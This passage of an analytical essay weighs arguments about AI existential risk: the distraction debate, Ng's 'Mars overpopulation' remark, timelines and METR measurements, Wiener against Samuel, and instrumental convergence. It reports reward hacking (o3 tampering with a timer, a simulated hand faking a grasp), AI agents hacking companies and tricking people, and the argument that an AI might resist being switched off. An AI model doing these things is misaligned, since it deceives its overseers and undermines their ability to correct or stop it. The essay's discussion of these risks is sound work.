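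Price concludes from such cases that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it has to be before people can safely ignore it. NASA's managers aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of losing the shuttle, while engineers put the actual risk at about 1 in 100. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights, and Price suggests that rate as a crude upper limit on the risk from a technology that might kill everyone. By this standard, a listener who gives a warning about AI only a 2% chance of being right still can't safely ignore it.

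An obvious objection is that anyone could then demand attention by inventing a terrible enough disaster. Price answers that people should consider the expertise of those giving the warning, and that the probabilities claimed for AI are far from tiny. This is sensible, but it brings back surface signs, since Price now trusts the warning partly because of who gives it. Cegłowski's distrust also rests partly on who believes the warning.

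### Polite scepticism and a mock prize

Experts did not always side with those who worried about AI. In 2008, Eric Horvitz, president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up a panel of leading researchers to consider the long-term future of AI. AAAI's *Report from the Panel Chairs* reproduces the panel's brief, which was to address the "myths and potential realities" behind people's anxieties. The members met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had discussed the dangers of genetic engineering in 1975.

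Horvitz and Selman (2009) reported in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* that the panel was sceptical of both an intelligence explosion and large-scale loss of control. The group that studied these concerns suggested telling the public that radical outcomes were unlikely and that scientists felt comfortable. Bart Selman, who chaired the panel with Horvitz, later recalled in his slides *Intelligence Explosion* that warnings came from outside the field and that the panel found them "too alarmist".

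The group was sceptical, but it didn't ridicule or dismiss the research. Much of what it and a second group proposed would now count as AI safety research. The first group wanted more work on understanding and verifying what complex systems might do, to minimise unexpected outcomes. Some of its members also wanted researchers to define an intelligence explosion properly so they could study how likely it was. The second group recommended preparing for malicious software that could learn about its victims and act in secret, although the chairs knew of no such attacks at the time.

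The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, used to give an annual Luddite Award, named after the English workers who smashed mechanical looms in the early nineteenth century. For the 2015 award, ITIF (2015) listed ten nominees it considered hostile to innovation, including the state of Wyoming for outlawing citizen science, the paper industry for opposing electronic labels, and "alarmists" who "tout an artificial intelligence apocalypse". ITIF (2016) announced in January that the alarmists, among whom it named Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking, had won with 27% of the public vote.

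ITIF's president, Robert Atkinson, did not think that Musk and Hawking were Luddites. He called them pioneers of science and technology, and noted that hardly anyone invested as much as Musk in AI research, including research to make AI safe. He objected that "sci-fi doomsday scenarios" frighten politicians and the public, who might then support less AI research. That may be true, but a warning's effects on research support don't show whether the warning is correct.

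The prize was not a careful judgement on anyone. ACM Ubiquity's *Spike those "Luddite" Awards*, a critical blog post, notes that the year before Musk was named a Luddite, the main award went to states that had stopped his company, Tesla, from selling cars directly to customers.

### The distraction argument

ITIF complained that alarmists distract people from the benefits of AI, but most critics who speak of distraction today mean distraction from its harms. Cegłowski makes this second complaint at the end of his talk, where he compares believers to atomic scientists who worried so much about igniting the atmosphere that they forgot they were making nuclear weapons. He thinks the pressing questions are about surveillance, exploitation and carelessness, and that the people who control the technology are too distracted to ask them.

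*Nature* took up the charge in a 2023 editorial and added that it suits technology companies when people imagine AI as an all-powerful machine, because this encourages investment and weakens the case for regulation. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the combined argument like this:

1. Talk of existential risk has four effects. It increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for self-regulation, lets AI companies direct public debate towards future risks, and leads politicians to legislate for future systems.
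2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today.
3. Therefore, it distracts from the harm AI does today.

The argument is valid, so any problem must be in the premises. Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each effect exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI, for instance, rose almost eightfold from 2022 to $25.2 billion in 2023. They see no evidence that fear of extinction caused this, and think it more likely that ChatGPT's success led to both the investment and the fear. AI executives do have a lot of influence on policy, but so do executives in other industries. Tobacco and energy companies gained their influence without warning of existential risk, and usually played down the risks of their products.

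California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on present problems such as deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. If talk of extinction had dominated the legislative agenda, one would expect the reverse.

The second premise holds only if attention to one danger leaves less for another. Swoboda and colleagues reply that attention to one may also interest people in related dangers. They cite Grunewald, who found in a 2023 analysis that Google searches for AI ethics had held steady or grown and that organisations in the field were still receiving money. But they concede that some distraction is possible. For example, someone worried about bias may want to spend money on cleaning up training data, which may seem useless to someone worried about loss of control.

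Their reply is stronger on some points than on others. They doubt that companies steer debate towards the future, and cite OpenAI employees who complained that the company's agreements stopped them from warning regulators. But a company's chief executive could easily warn about extinction while its lawyers kept staff quiet about recent mistakes. Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, so he is not neutral, though he may well be right.

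The claim that warnings about extinction monopolise public attention looks doubtful. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that such warnings have not produced lasting public engagement. They tested messages on 1,063 people and recommend talking about jobs, relationships and mental health instead. Their advice is about how to mobilise people and has no bearing on whether extinction is likely.

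### An experiment with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi tested the distraction charge directly in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Each person read either no headlines or five headlines with short introductions on one theme: AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the results.

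Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were, and how much they would matter. The headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's ability to cause such a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If they also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows how those ratings differed from the ratings of people who read no headlines.

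| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause them | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's ability to cause them | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's ability to cause them | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| How much they would matter | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| How much they would matter | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| How likely they are | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
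| How likely they are | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The P value is the probability of getting an effect at least this large if the headlines made no difference. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it because they tested many hypotheses, and the more tests researchers run, the more flukes they get. By convention, a value below 0.05 counts as significant.

Only one of the seven effects fits the distraction charge. It narrowly misses significance, and the larger third study did not reproduce it. The only significant effect goes the other way. People who read about extinction rated AI as more capable of immediate harm. Hoes had no obvious wish to defend people who worry about extinction. According to *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, she announced the result in a post that called their concern "sci-fi doom".

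The experiments are good evidence that a few headlines about extinction don't make people care much less about bias or job losses. They can't show how money or legislative time gets divided, because people can rate two risks as equally serious while a funder with a fixed budget still has to choose between them. Five headlines are also very little exposure compared with years of news coverage, and the participants were members of the public rather than legislators or the heads of research funds. Hoes and Gilardi did ask some people about AI policy and offered some a petition to sign, but their short article doesn't include those results. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes was more cautious than the paper's title, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

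To find out whether talk of extinction has drawn funding away from present harms, someone would have to compare what governments and foundations spent on those harms before and after such talk became common, and estimate what they would have spent without it. Even a large effect would only be a reason to divide the money better.

### Who takes it seriously in 2026

Ten years after Cegłowski compared people worried about superintelligence to robed cultists at the door, the concern has mainstream support. In 2025, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and the public strongly supports it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* put the number of signatories at over 50,000, including five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and politicians from the left and right.

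In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement in which they ask the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing AI development, should that become necessary. They don't ask anyone to slow down now. Nolan lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, counted 1,224 signatures a day after publication and wrote that both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the letter. Almost a quarter of the signatories were anonymous in a slightly earlier copy of the list, which the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved as *Pacing the Frontier*.

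Altman, Cegłowski's favourite example, has now also discussed the "need" to slow down, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Some politicians are just as worried. In September, the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026) described recent incidents, in which AI agents hacked companies and tried to trick people into installing malicious software, as a "warning shot".

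There are still doubters. Boing Boing still tells its readers about the "nerd Apocalypse", and some academics reject the most extreme claims after examining them. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) examines each step from an intelligence explosion to human extinction. This is more useful than mockery because readers can check which step is supposed to fail.

Some people also still suspect that the warnings serve the companies. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), a member of the New York State Assembly says that technology companies have long said one thing in public and paid lobbyists "to do the very opposite". This is a good reason to watch what the companies lobby for. But if they warn of a danger and then lobby against laws to reduce it, the public has more reason to worry about the danger.

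These signatures don't prove the claim. The signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" work for a handful of companies, read much the same research and talk to each other, so their 1,200 signatures represent fewer than 1,200 independent judgements. They agreed to a carefully worded request, and may disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. If the opinion of prominent researchers could settle the matter, the AAAI panel would have settled it in favour of the sceptics in 2009.

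The signatures do undermine the argument from appearances. Someone who dismissed the idea in 2016 because its believers looked like a cult should be more inclined to accept it now that they include chief scientists and Nobel laureates. Anyone who thinks those credentials are a poor reason to reconsider should not have dismissed the idea over its believers' appearance either.

Selman wrote that about five years after the 2009 AAAI panel, many researchers had become more concerned because progress seemed to be speeding up, and above all because machines were finally learning to see and hear. This explanation has little to do with appearances. The panel's members had seen no need for urgent action because AI was advancing slowly, a view people can hold without thinking anyone is a crank.

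## It is too early: Andrew Ng's comparison with overpopulation on Mars, 2015

The best-known statement of the view that AI safety can wait comes from Andrew Ng. In 2015 he was chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, after teaching AI at Stanford and leading the Google Brain project. His remark was probably first published in Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, an interview that first appeared on the news site Fusion. A notice of the interview on the robotics website Robohub, also titled *The case against killer robots*, is dated 27 February 2015.

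When the interviewer asked about warnings from Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking, Ng compared trying to stop AI from turning evil with "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". He said people may be dying of pollution there in a few hundred years, which would be a pressing problem, but working on it today isn't productive. AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, he said, and he didn't know how to work productively on something so distant.

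Ng used the comparison often. In an interview with Caleb Garling, which the blog Ciencia en Canoa reposted as *Andrew Ng* (2015), he asked how anyone could "productively worry about this problem now". Higginbotham (2016), in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, reports that he repeated the comparison at a conference in San Francisco. He also used it in a Quora answer that HuffPost republished as *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*, adding that fear of "evil killer AI" was already leading policymakers to waste resources on a phantom.

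The remark contains two claims:

1. Dangerous AI is very far off.
2. Nobody can do useful work on the danger until it is nearer.

Ng's argument depends on two claims: that the danger is far off, and that nobody can do useful work on it yet. If the danger is far off but the work takes a long time, people should start early. If the danger is near and nobody can do anything about it, the situation is terrible, which is no reason to dismiss the problem.

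The comparison with Mars makes the second claim look obvious. The forum discussion *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* (UFAI stands for "unfriendly AI") pointed out that it would be absurd to work on overpopulation there before several other things have happened. Mars would also fill up slowly, so the settlers would have decades to notice. In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell instead compared AI development to a plan to move everyone to Mars without thinking about what they will breathe. That fits better, because AI companies are openly trying to build the kind of AI in question, and people normally work on the air supply before the launch.

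Ng had reasonable grounds for thinking that human-level AI needed new ideas. Translation programs were trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, yet they translated worse than people who had read a fraction of it. Most of the value of AI came from supervised learning, in which a system learns from examples that people have labelled, and labelled examples are scarce. But in the Quora answer Ng also wrote that he was excited about learning from unlabelled data, and that nobody could predict when a breakthrough would come. Today's language models do most of their learning from unlabelled text, and most of them use the transformer, a network design from a 2017 paper on machine translation. Ng was right that new ideas were needed, but this gave him little reason to think that finding them would take centuries.

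### "No one knows, they just guess"

The roboticist Rodney Brooks had made a similar case a few months earlier. In *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), which Robohub republished that November, he called it a mistake to worry about malevolent AI in the next few hundred years. Part of the essay is about whether machines can have intentions, and the rest is about how far off such AI is.

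Brooks argues that faster computers won't produce intelligence by themselves. Winged aircraft had existed for over a century before engineers got one to land on a branch as birds do, which they did by working out the mathematics of stalling. Researchers on the Cyc project had spent twenty years writing down millions of common-sense statements, and still had no system with even a simple understanding of the world. Nobody had simulated a worm's brain well enough to reproduce all of the worm's behavior.

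MIRI's reply, *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines*, called the point about aircraft entirely correct. But that point shows only that computing power is not enough. To justify "centuries", Brooks would also have to know how many more discoveries are needed and how long each will take.

Brooks then cited a study that makes his own forecast harder to believe. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala had examined 95 predictions of human-level AI made since 1950. Experts did no better than anyone else, and suspiciously many predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away. Brooks concluded that "no one knows, they just guess". In the next paragraph he made his own forecast, that with spectacular luck AI might have the intentionality of a lizard in 30 years.

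In a comment that MIRI quotes, Sotala called this slightly curious. If nobody knows, he wrote, people shouldn't be too confident in either direction. For example, suppose you have no idea when AGI will arrive, so you spread your probability evenly over the next 300 years. That gives it a 10% chance of arriving in the next 30. You would need to know something about when AGI will arrive to put that figure close to zero.

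Brooks could reply that he does know something, because he has spent his career building robots and has seen how hard it is. This is the best defence of his forecast, but the study he cites found that expertise of this kind did not help.

Russell likes to use a story about nuclear physics to illustrate how wrong an expert can be. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". Leó Szilárd read about the speech in *The Times* the next day and, in Russell's telling, thought of the nuclear chain reaction within 24 hours.

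The story shows that a great expert can be wrong about his own field, but little more. Szilárd had only an idea, and he didn't yet know which element would work. Chemists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and the first reactor ran in December 1942. People also retell the story because Rutherford was wrong, and they rarely tell stories about the experts who correctly said that perpetual motion was impossible. Experts have also been too optimistic about their own fields. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

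### Where forecasts stand

Few forecasters now give dates as distant as Ng's. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports one of the slower forecasts, from a panel of experts that the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed in April and May 2026. Under the survey's demanding definition, AGI is a system better than 90% of professionals in every occupation that is not mainly physical. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. Assuming it arrives by then, the median forecast was 2050.

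People often leave out the "if". Half of 80% is 40%, so the panel's answers imply a chance of roughly 40% by 2050. This is only approximate, because the two medians may come from different people. The answers also leave a 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. They therefore give some support to someone who expects a long wait, but a 40% chance within 24 years is too high to assume that AGI is "hundreds of years from now".

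In July 2026, forecasters on the website Metaculus expected the first general AI system in October 2032. Their definition includes a robot that can assemble a complicated model car, which the institute's definition does not. The AI Impacts survey gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. In Field's smaller survey, however, 42% of the researchers said AGI was too far away to worry about.

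Brooks would point out that 2042 was 18 years away when researchers gave that answer, and that 2050 is 24 years away now. Both fall within the 15 to 25 years that people have predicted for human-level AI since the 1950s. That is a good reason to distrust the exact dates. However, Nick Bostrom, whom MIRI quotes, said the expected date used to recede by about a year every year, whereas AI Impacts' date has become 19 years earlier over eight years.

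### What the measurements show

Measurements of existing systems don't depend on anyone's guess about the future. The most famous are by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gave the same tasks to AI models. It fitted a curve showing how a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, so a model with a one-hour horizon completes about half the tasks that take a person an hour.

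By May 2026 the horizon had reached at least 16 hours, for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and it had been doubling about every four months. If that trend continued, the horizon would grow eightfold each year, from 16 hours to 128 hours (about three working weeks) after one year and 1,024 hours (about half a working year) after two.

There are good reasons not to read the chart this way. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that 50% is a low bar, since an employee who failed at half of their tasks would soon lose their job. Ng made a related point about self-driving cars in 2015, telling Garling that machine learning is good at raising accuracy from 90% to 99% but not at reaching 99.99%. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, adds that the tasks are unrealistic. A computer can score all of them, none involves working with or against other agents, and mistakes carry a penalty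 in only a few.

The time-horizon scale is also uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that errors in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 16 hours might really be 7 hours or 37. At one doubling every four months, that is about five months of progress, which would hardly affect a decision about whether to start safety research. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. It could still be biased if METR recruited better people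 for the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check this.

METR tried to address some of these criticisms in a November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes much longer tasks and some that require judgement. The models kept improving quickly on tasks whose answers a computer can check. But when METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

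Data from real work also support the slow view. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents succeeded at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. On METR's tasks, the best models had reached about the same success rate on work that would take a person 16 hours or more. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes from such figures that the charts badly overstate what AI can do, and that the gap between the charts and real work is growing. He is persuasive about the gap, but OpenAI's figure had doubled from 23% in March, so progress on real work is still fast, even if it is slower than the charts suggest.

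Other evidence suggests that progress is speeding up. METR spent 11 weeks investigating how Anthropic uses AI in its own research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Staff using the most capable internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive. Since the estimated rate of progress had less than doubled, either they overestimated the gain or something else was holding the research back.

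Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), writes that by a naive extrapolation, AI systems that develop their own successors are less than a year away. He adds that the acceleration METR found at Anthropic has come several months earlier than in *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project that many people considered wildly fast when it appeared. He admits the estimates could be wrong or progress could hit a bottleneck. Outsiders can't easily judge this because the published report leaves out much of the analysis of bottlenecks.

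Ng's first claim may therefore be true, but it is no longer a safe assumption. AGI may well be decades away, and current models' weakness at judgement is a serious reason to think so, but nobody has evidence that would justify planning as if it were centuries away.

### When to start

Safety research may need to start now even if AGI is decades away. As an invented example, suppose AGI has a 10% chance of arriving within 10 years, 25% within 20 and 40% within 30, and researchers need 20 years to develop reliable safety methods.

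- If they start now, they finish in 20 years, and there is a 25% chance that AGI comes first.
- If they start in ten years, they finish in 30 years, and there is a 40% chance that AGI comes first.

Waiting adds 15 percentage points to the risk of being unprepared, even though AGI will probably not arrive within 30 years. MIRI makes the same point with longer periods. Learning that AGI is 200 years away would not be much consolation if safe AGI were 250 years away. MIRI also quotes the computer scientist Kathleen Fisher, who observes that security research usually lags behind research on new capabilities, partly because security costs money without adding anything customers can see.

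The example assumes that AGI has some chance of arriving in the next 30 years. If it had none, waiting ten years would do no harm. The example also assumes that a larger team can't do 20 years of work in five, and that no clear warning will come 20 years in advance. These assumptions seem reasonable for basic research, but they may be wrong.

The most important assumption is that the work takes equally long whenever it starts. Suppose that in ten years people will know much better what AGI looks like, and that the work will then take 8 years instead of 20. Researchers who wait will finish 18 years from now, two years before those who start now. In this example, waiting ten years leads to an earlier finish if it shortens the work by more than half.

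A better argument for waiting than the one about Mars is that early researchers may spend years studying the wrong kind of system. Cryptographers began designing codes that quantum computers can't break long before anyone could build a large quantum computer, and the US standards agency published its first finished standards for such codes in August 2024. But they had known since 1994 which calculation such a machine could do and which codes it would break. AI safety researchers had no such description of AGI. Some of their early work is now old enough to check.

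### What became of the early research

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" appeared in 2016, a year after Ng's remark. Its first author, Dario Amodei, had worked in Ng's laboratory at Baidu and now runs Anthropic. He and his colleagues described five problems and illustrated each with an imaginary cleaning robot.

| Problem | What the robot might do | What carried over to today's models |
|---|---|---|
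| Side effects | Knock over a vase because this lets it clean faster | The problem, but few of the methods |
| Reward hacking | Switch off its camera so that it sees no mess | The problem, almost unchanged |
| Scalable oversight | Throw away something valuable because it can't ask about every object | The problem and some of the methods |
| Safe exploration | Try a wet mop on an electrical socket | The problem, and the idea of practising in a simulation |
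| Distributional shift | Use habits from an office on a factory floor | The problem, in a much wider range of situations |

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) predates chatbots that write software, yet all five problems it describes apply to them. Reward hacking is the clearest case. The paper gives the example of a cleaning robot that, when rewarded for seeing no mess, turns off its camera. In 2025 METR reported that OpenAI's o3 model did something similar. When asked to make a program run faster, it sometimes tampered with the timer instead.

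The methods did less well. Researchers proposed mathematical penalties for systems that change their surroundings too much, and tested them mostly in small simulated grids. Developers rarely use such penalties, which are hard to apply to a model that edits files and sends emails because almost everything it does changes something. The five problems survived partly because they are broad enough to fit nearly any AI system, though that breadth is also desirable in research on a technology that doesn't exist yet.

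One early method was very successful. In 2017 Paul Christiano, who also co-wrote "Concrete Problems", and his colleagues trained simulated robots and programs that played old video games by showing people pairs of short video clips and asking which they preferred. With about 900 comparisons, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, which is hard to specify in a formula. A few years later OpenAI used the same approach to train language models to follow instructions, and it became part of how ChatGPT works. The method doesn't solve alignment, because people sometimes prefer answers that only look good. In the 2017 experiments, one simulated hand learned to hover between the camera and an object so that it seemed to be holding the object. Still, this was safety work that proved useful for a kind of system hardly anyone had foreseen, and it was done two years after Ng said he did not know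 how to do any.

The more theoretical programmes support the objection. In its 2014 research agenda, MIRI asked how an ideal agent should make decisions, how it should reason about mathematical facts it hasn't had time to work out, and how it could trust a successor smarter than itself. Much of this work concerned hypothetical agents whose goals and reasoning someone could write down precisely. Today's developers train a network and then try to find out what it has learned, so the theorems have had little influence on how they build or test models. One question from the agenda, how to make a capable system accept correction, is now a practical concern, but developers don't use the mathematical solutions proposed at the time. In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would put public communication and policy ahead of technical research.

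MIRI's researchers could answer that they were preparing for systems far more capable than today's, so it is too soon to call the work wasted. They may be right, but it is not yet a success either, and a funder in 2015 had reason to worry that such research was premature. The sensible response was to favour problems that would matter for many kinds of system and to test methods on existing systems. Funding nothing would have meant going without the method that Christiano and his colleagues developed.

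In 2015 Ng saw no way for the software he worked on to turn evil, and no productive way to prepare for the day when it might, but he now thinks engineers should be working on how to control it. He still dismisses warnings of extinction as science fiction. Constantin (2026), in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*, reports that he said so to a US Senate forum in 2023 and again in September 2026. But at a summit in New Delhi, where he accused companies of stoking fear to get rid of competitors, he also acknowledged that there was "important engineering work to be done to corral the AI systems" (NDTV Profit, *'A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make'*, 2026). He described the attack by OpenAI agents on the company Hugging Face as a matter of engineering problems to be solved.

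## A machine has no will and can be switched off: Samuel against Wiener, 1960, and LeCun against Russell, 2019

When Ng said in 2015 that he saw no way for his software to turn evil, he was repeating an old reassurance. According to this argument, a machine can't turn against anyone because it has no will of its own, and people can switch it off if it misbehaves. Arthur Samuel and Norbert Wiener argued about this in *Science* in 1960, when the best chess programs played about as well as a fair amateur.

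Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) attacked the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people haven't put into it. He also rejected the conclusion many people drew from it, that a machine must always remain under human control and that people could interfere with it or change its policy at any time.

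His main example was a program that played checkers (draughts) on IBM's computers. It scored every possible move using weighted factors, such as the value of the pieces gained and how freely pieces could move. From time to time it stopped playing and used the record of past games to work out which weights were most closely associated with winning. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat its programmer. It was still clumsy at finishing off an opponent, but people who played against it found its tactics original.

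Wiener accepted that people can perhaps understand any machine they build "sooner or later", but he worried that the understanding might come too late. A computer works so fast that people may understand what it did only long after it has finished, just as a driver may see a wall too late to brake. An off switch is useless to people who don't know when to press it, and Wiener warned that "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off." He compared this to locomotor ataxia, a condition in which a patient's muscles work but the patient can no longer sense their position and so can't stand up.

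For example, a bottle factory owner who programs his factory for maximum output may go bankrupt, with a warehouse full of unsellable bottles, before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener also imagined a learning machine that decides when to launch a nuclear attack. Nobody could train it on real nuclear wars, so it would have to learn from war games. If the rules for winning those games didn't match the country's actual interests, the machine might achieve a victory under the rules that destroyed the country.

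Wiener also retold "The Monkey's Paw", a story in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory. He advised that people who start a machine they can't effectively interfere with should be sure they have given it the purpose they really want, "and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

### Samuel's refutation

Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written the checkers program, published a reply in *Science* in September 1960 with the word "refutation" in its title. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces the central passage. "A machine is not a genie," Samuel wrote. He argued that it doesn't work by magic, has no will, and puts out nothing that hasn't been put in, except when it malfunctions. Any intentions it seems to have are its programmer's, or follow from the programmer's by rules the programmer specified. He thought anyone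 who disagreed must either believe in magic or think the human will is an illusion.

This is close to the objection Turing took from Lady Lovelace, but Samuel used it to argue that machines are safe. In *Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he called AI "neither a myth nor a threat to man".

Samuel explained his reasons more fully to *Fortune*. According to *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), he expected that machines would one day change their own rules, program other machines and even design more powerful ones. But he thought people would first have to understand how to do these things and then show the machines, so human understanding would always stay ahead.

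Samuel also said that his checkers program used only information and techniques that a person could know. It won because it could do in a few seconds an analysis that would take a person years. This supports Wiener, though Samuel meant it to be reassuring. If checking an analysis takes years, nobody can finish checking it before the machine acts on it.

Samuel admitted one possible exception, a machine as complex as the brain that could act independently of people. Researchers were already experimenting with simple networks of artificial neurons, such as Frank Rosenblatt's Perceptron, in which successful responses strengthened the connections. Samuel thought the chance of anyone building a reasonable copy of the brain was about the same as the chance of every American having a heart attack on the same night. Today's AI systems are networks of artificial neurons whose connection strengths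 are set by training, though they are not copies of the brain. Their developers often can't explain how a system reaches its answers, so Samuel turned out to be wrong that people would have to understand a skill before a machine could have it.

Samuel's statement that a machine has no will may still be true, and Wiener had never denied it. Samuel (1981), commenting on a Wiener paper from the early 1950s, quoted Wiener as saying that the dangers of the machine were not "those of an independent will" but came from "our own stupidities and shortcomings", which the machine embodied. Samuel thought this was still correct, but that Wiener had later developed an "almost paranoid obsession" with automation. He accused those who shared this obsession of blaming the computer for human failings.

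But Wiener blamed people in his later work too. The owner of the bottle factory goes bankrupt because he asked for the wrong thing. In U.S. News & World Report's *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interviewer asked Wiener whether computers might get the upper hand, and he replied that the danger was "essentially intellectual laziness". He and Samuel agreed that machines have no will but disagreed about how much harm they can do without one.

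Some modern critics argue much as Samuel did in 1981. Swoboda and colleagues call this the Argument from Human Frailty. The critics claim that AI can threaten humanity only if people are careless, ignorant or malicious, so it is enough to address those failings, without spending much on studying how an AI system might take over. Swoboda and colleagues agree that addressing them would prevent many serious harms. However, if every design mistake counts as a human failing, the argument means only that people can avoid disasters by avoiding mistakes. Someone still has to find out which mistakes lead to disasters, and this may require studying the scenarios that the critics want to ignore.

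### Getting exactly what you ask for

Samuel's argument also assumes that a machine which does exactly what people tell it will do what they want. Stuart Russell explains why this is often false in a reply to Rodney Brooks and others, which MIRI quotes. If a system optimises something with many variables but its objective depends on only some of them, it will often set the others to extreme values. If people care about one of those variables, they may hate the result.

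For example, suppose a program divides a hospital's budget of 100 units between beds (A) and nurses (B), and its objective counts only beds. Patients need beds and nurses together, so let the value to patients be the square root of A times B.

| Beds (A) | Nurses (B) | Program's score | Value to patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 80 | 20 | 80 | 40 |
| 90 | 10 | 90 | 30 |
| 99 | 1 | 99 | about 10 |
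| 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

An even split is worth 50 to the patients, the most they can get. The program has no will, but its score rises with every unit it moves from nurses to beds, so it chooses 100 beds and no nurses, which is worth 0 to the patients.

The table also shows why a mistake in the objective can get worse as a system becomes more capable. With a mediocre program that gets only as far as 80 beds, the patients lose a fifth of the value. They might complain so little that the hospital concludes the objective is fine. With a better program and the same objective, they would then lose all of the value.

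An obvious repair is to require at least 10 units for nurses. The program would then spend exactly 10 on them, and the value to patients would be 30, much better than 0 but still well below 50. The repair also works only because someone remembered the nurses. If the patients need medicine too, and neither the objective nor the rule mentions it, the program will spend nothing on medicine.

The harm depends on what people value. If patients cared only about the total number of units, every split would be worth 100 to them, and leaving nurses out of the objective would do no harm. Russell says only "often". A real hospital would also notice that it had no nurses and switch the program off, so it matters whether people can rely on the switch.

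### Why a machine without instincts might resist

In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems with very different objectives would share many instrumental goals, the kind that help with almost any other goal. Nick Bostrom later called this the instrumental convergence thesis. Swoboda and colleagues list four such goals, and a sufficiently capable version of the hospital program could have reason to pursue all of them:

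- **Self-preservation.** If the hospital switches the program off, it can't add any more beds.
- **Resources.** A larger budget pays for more beds.
- **Better thinking.** More accurate forecasts and cleverer plans also lead to more beds.
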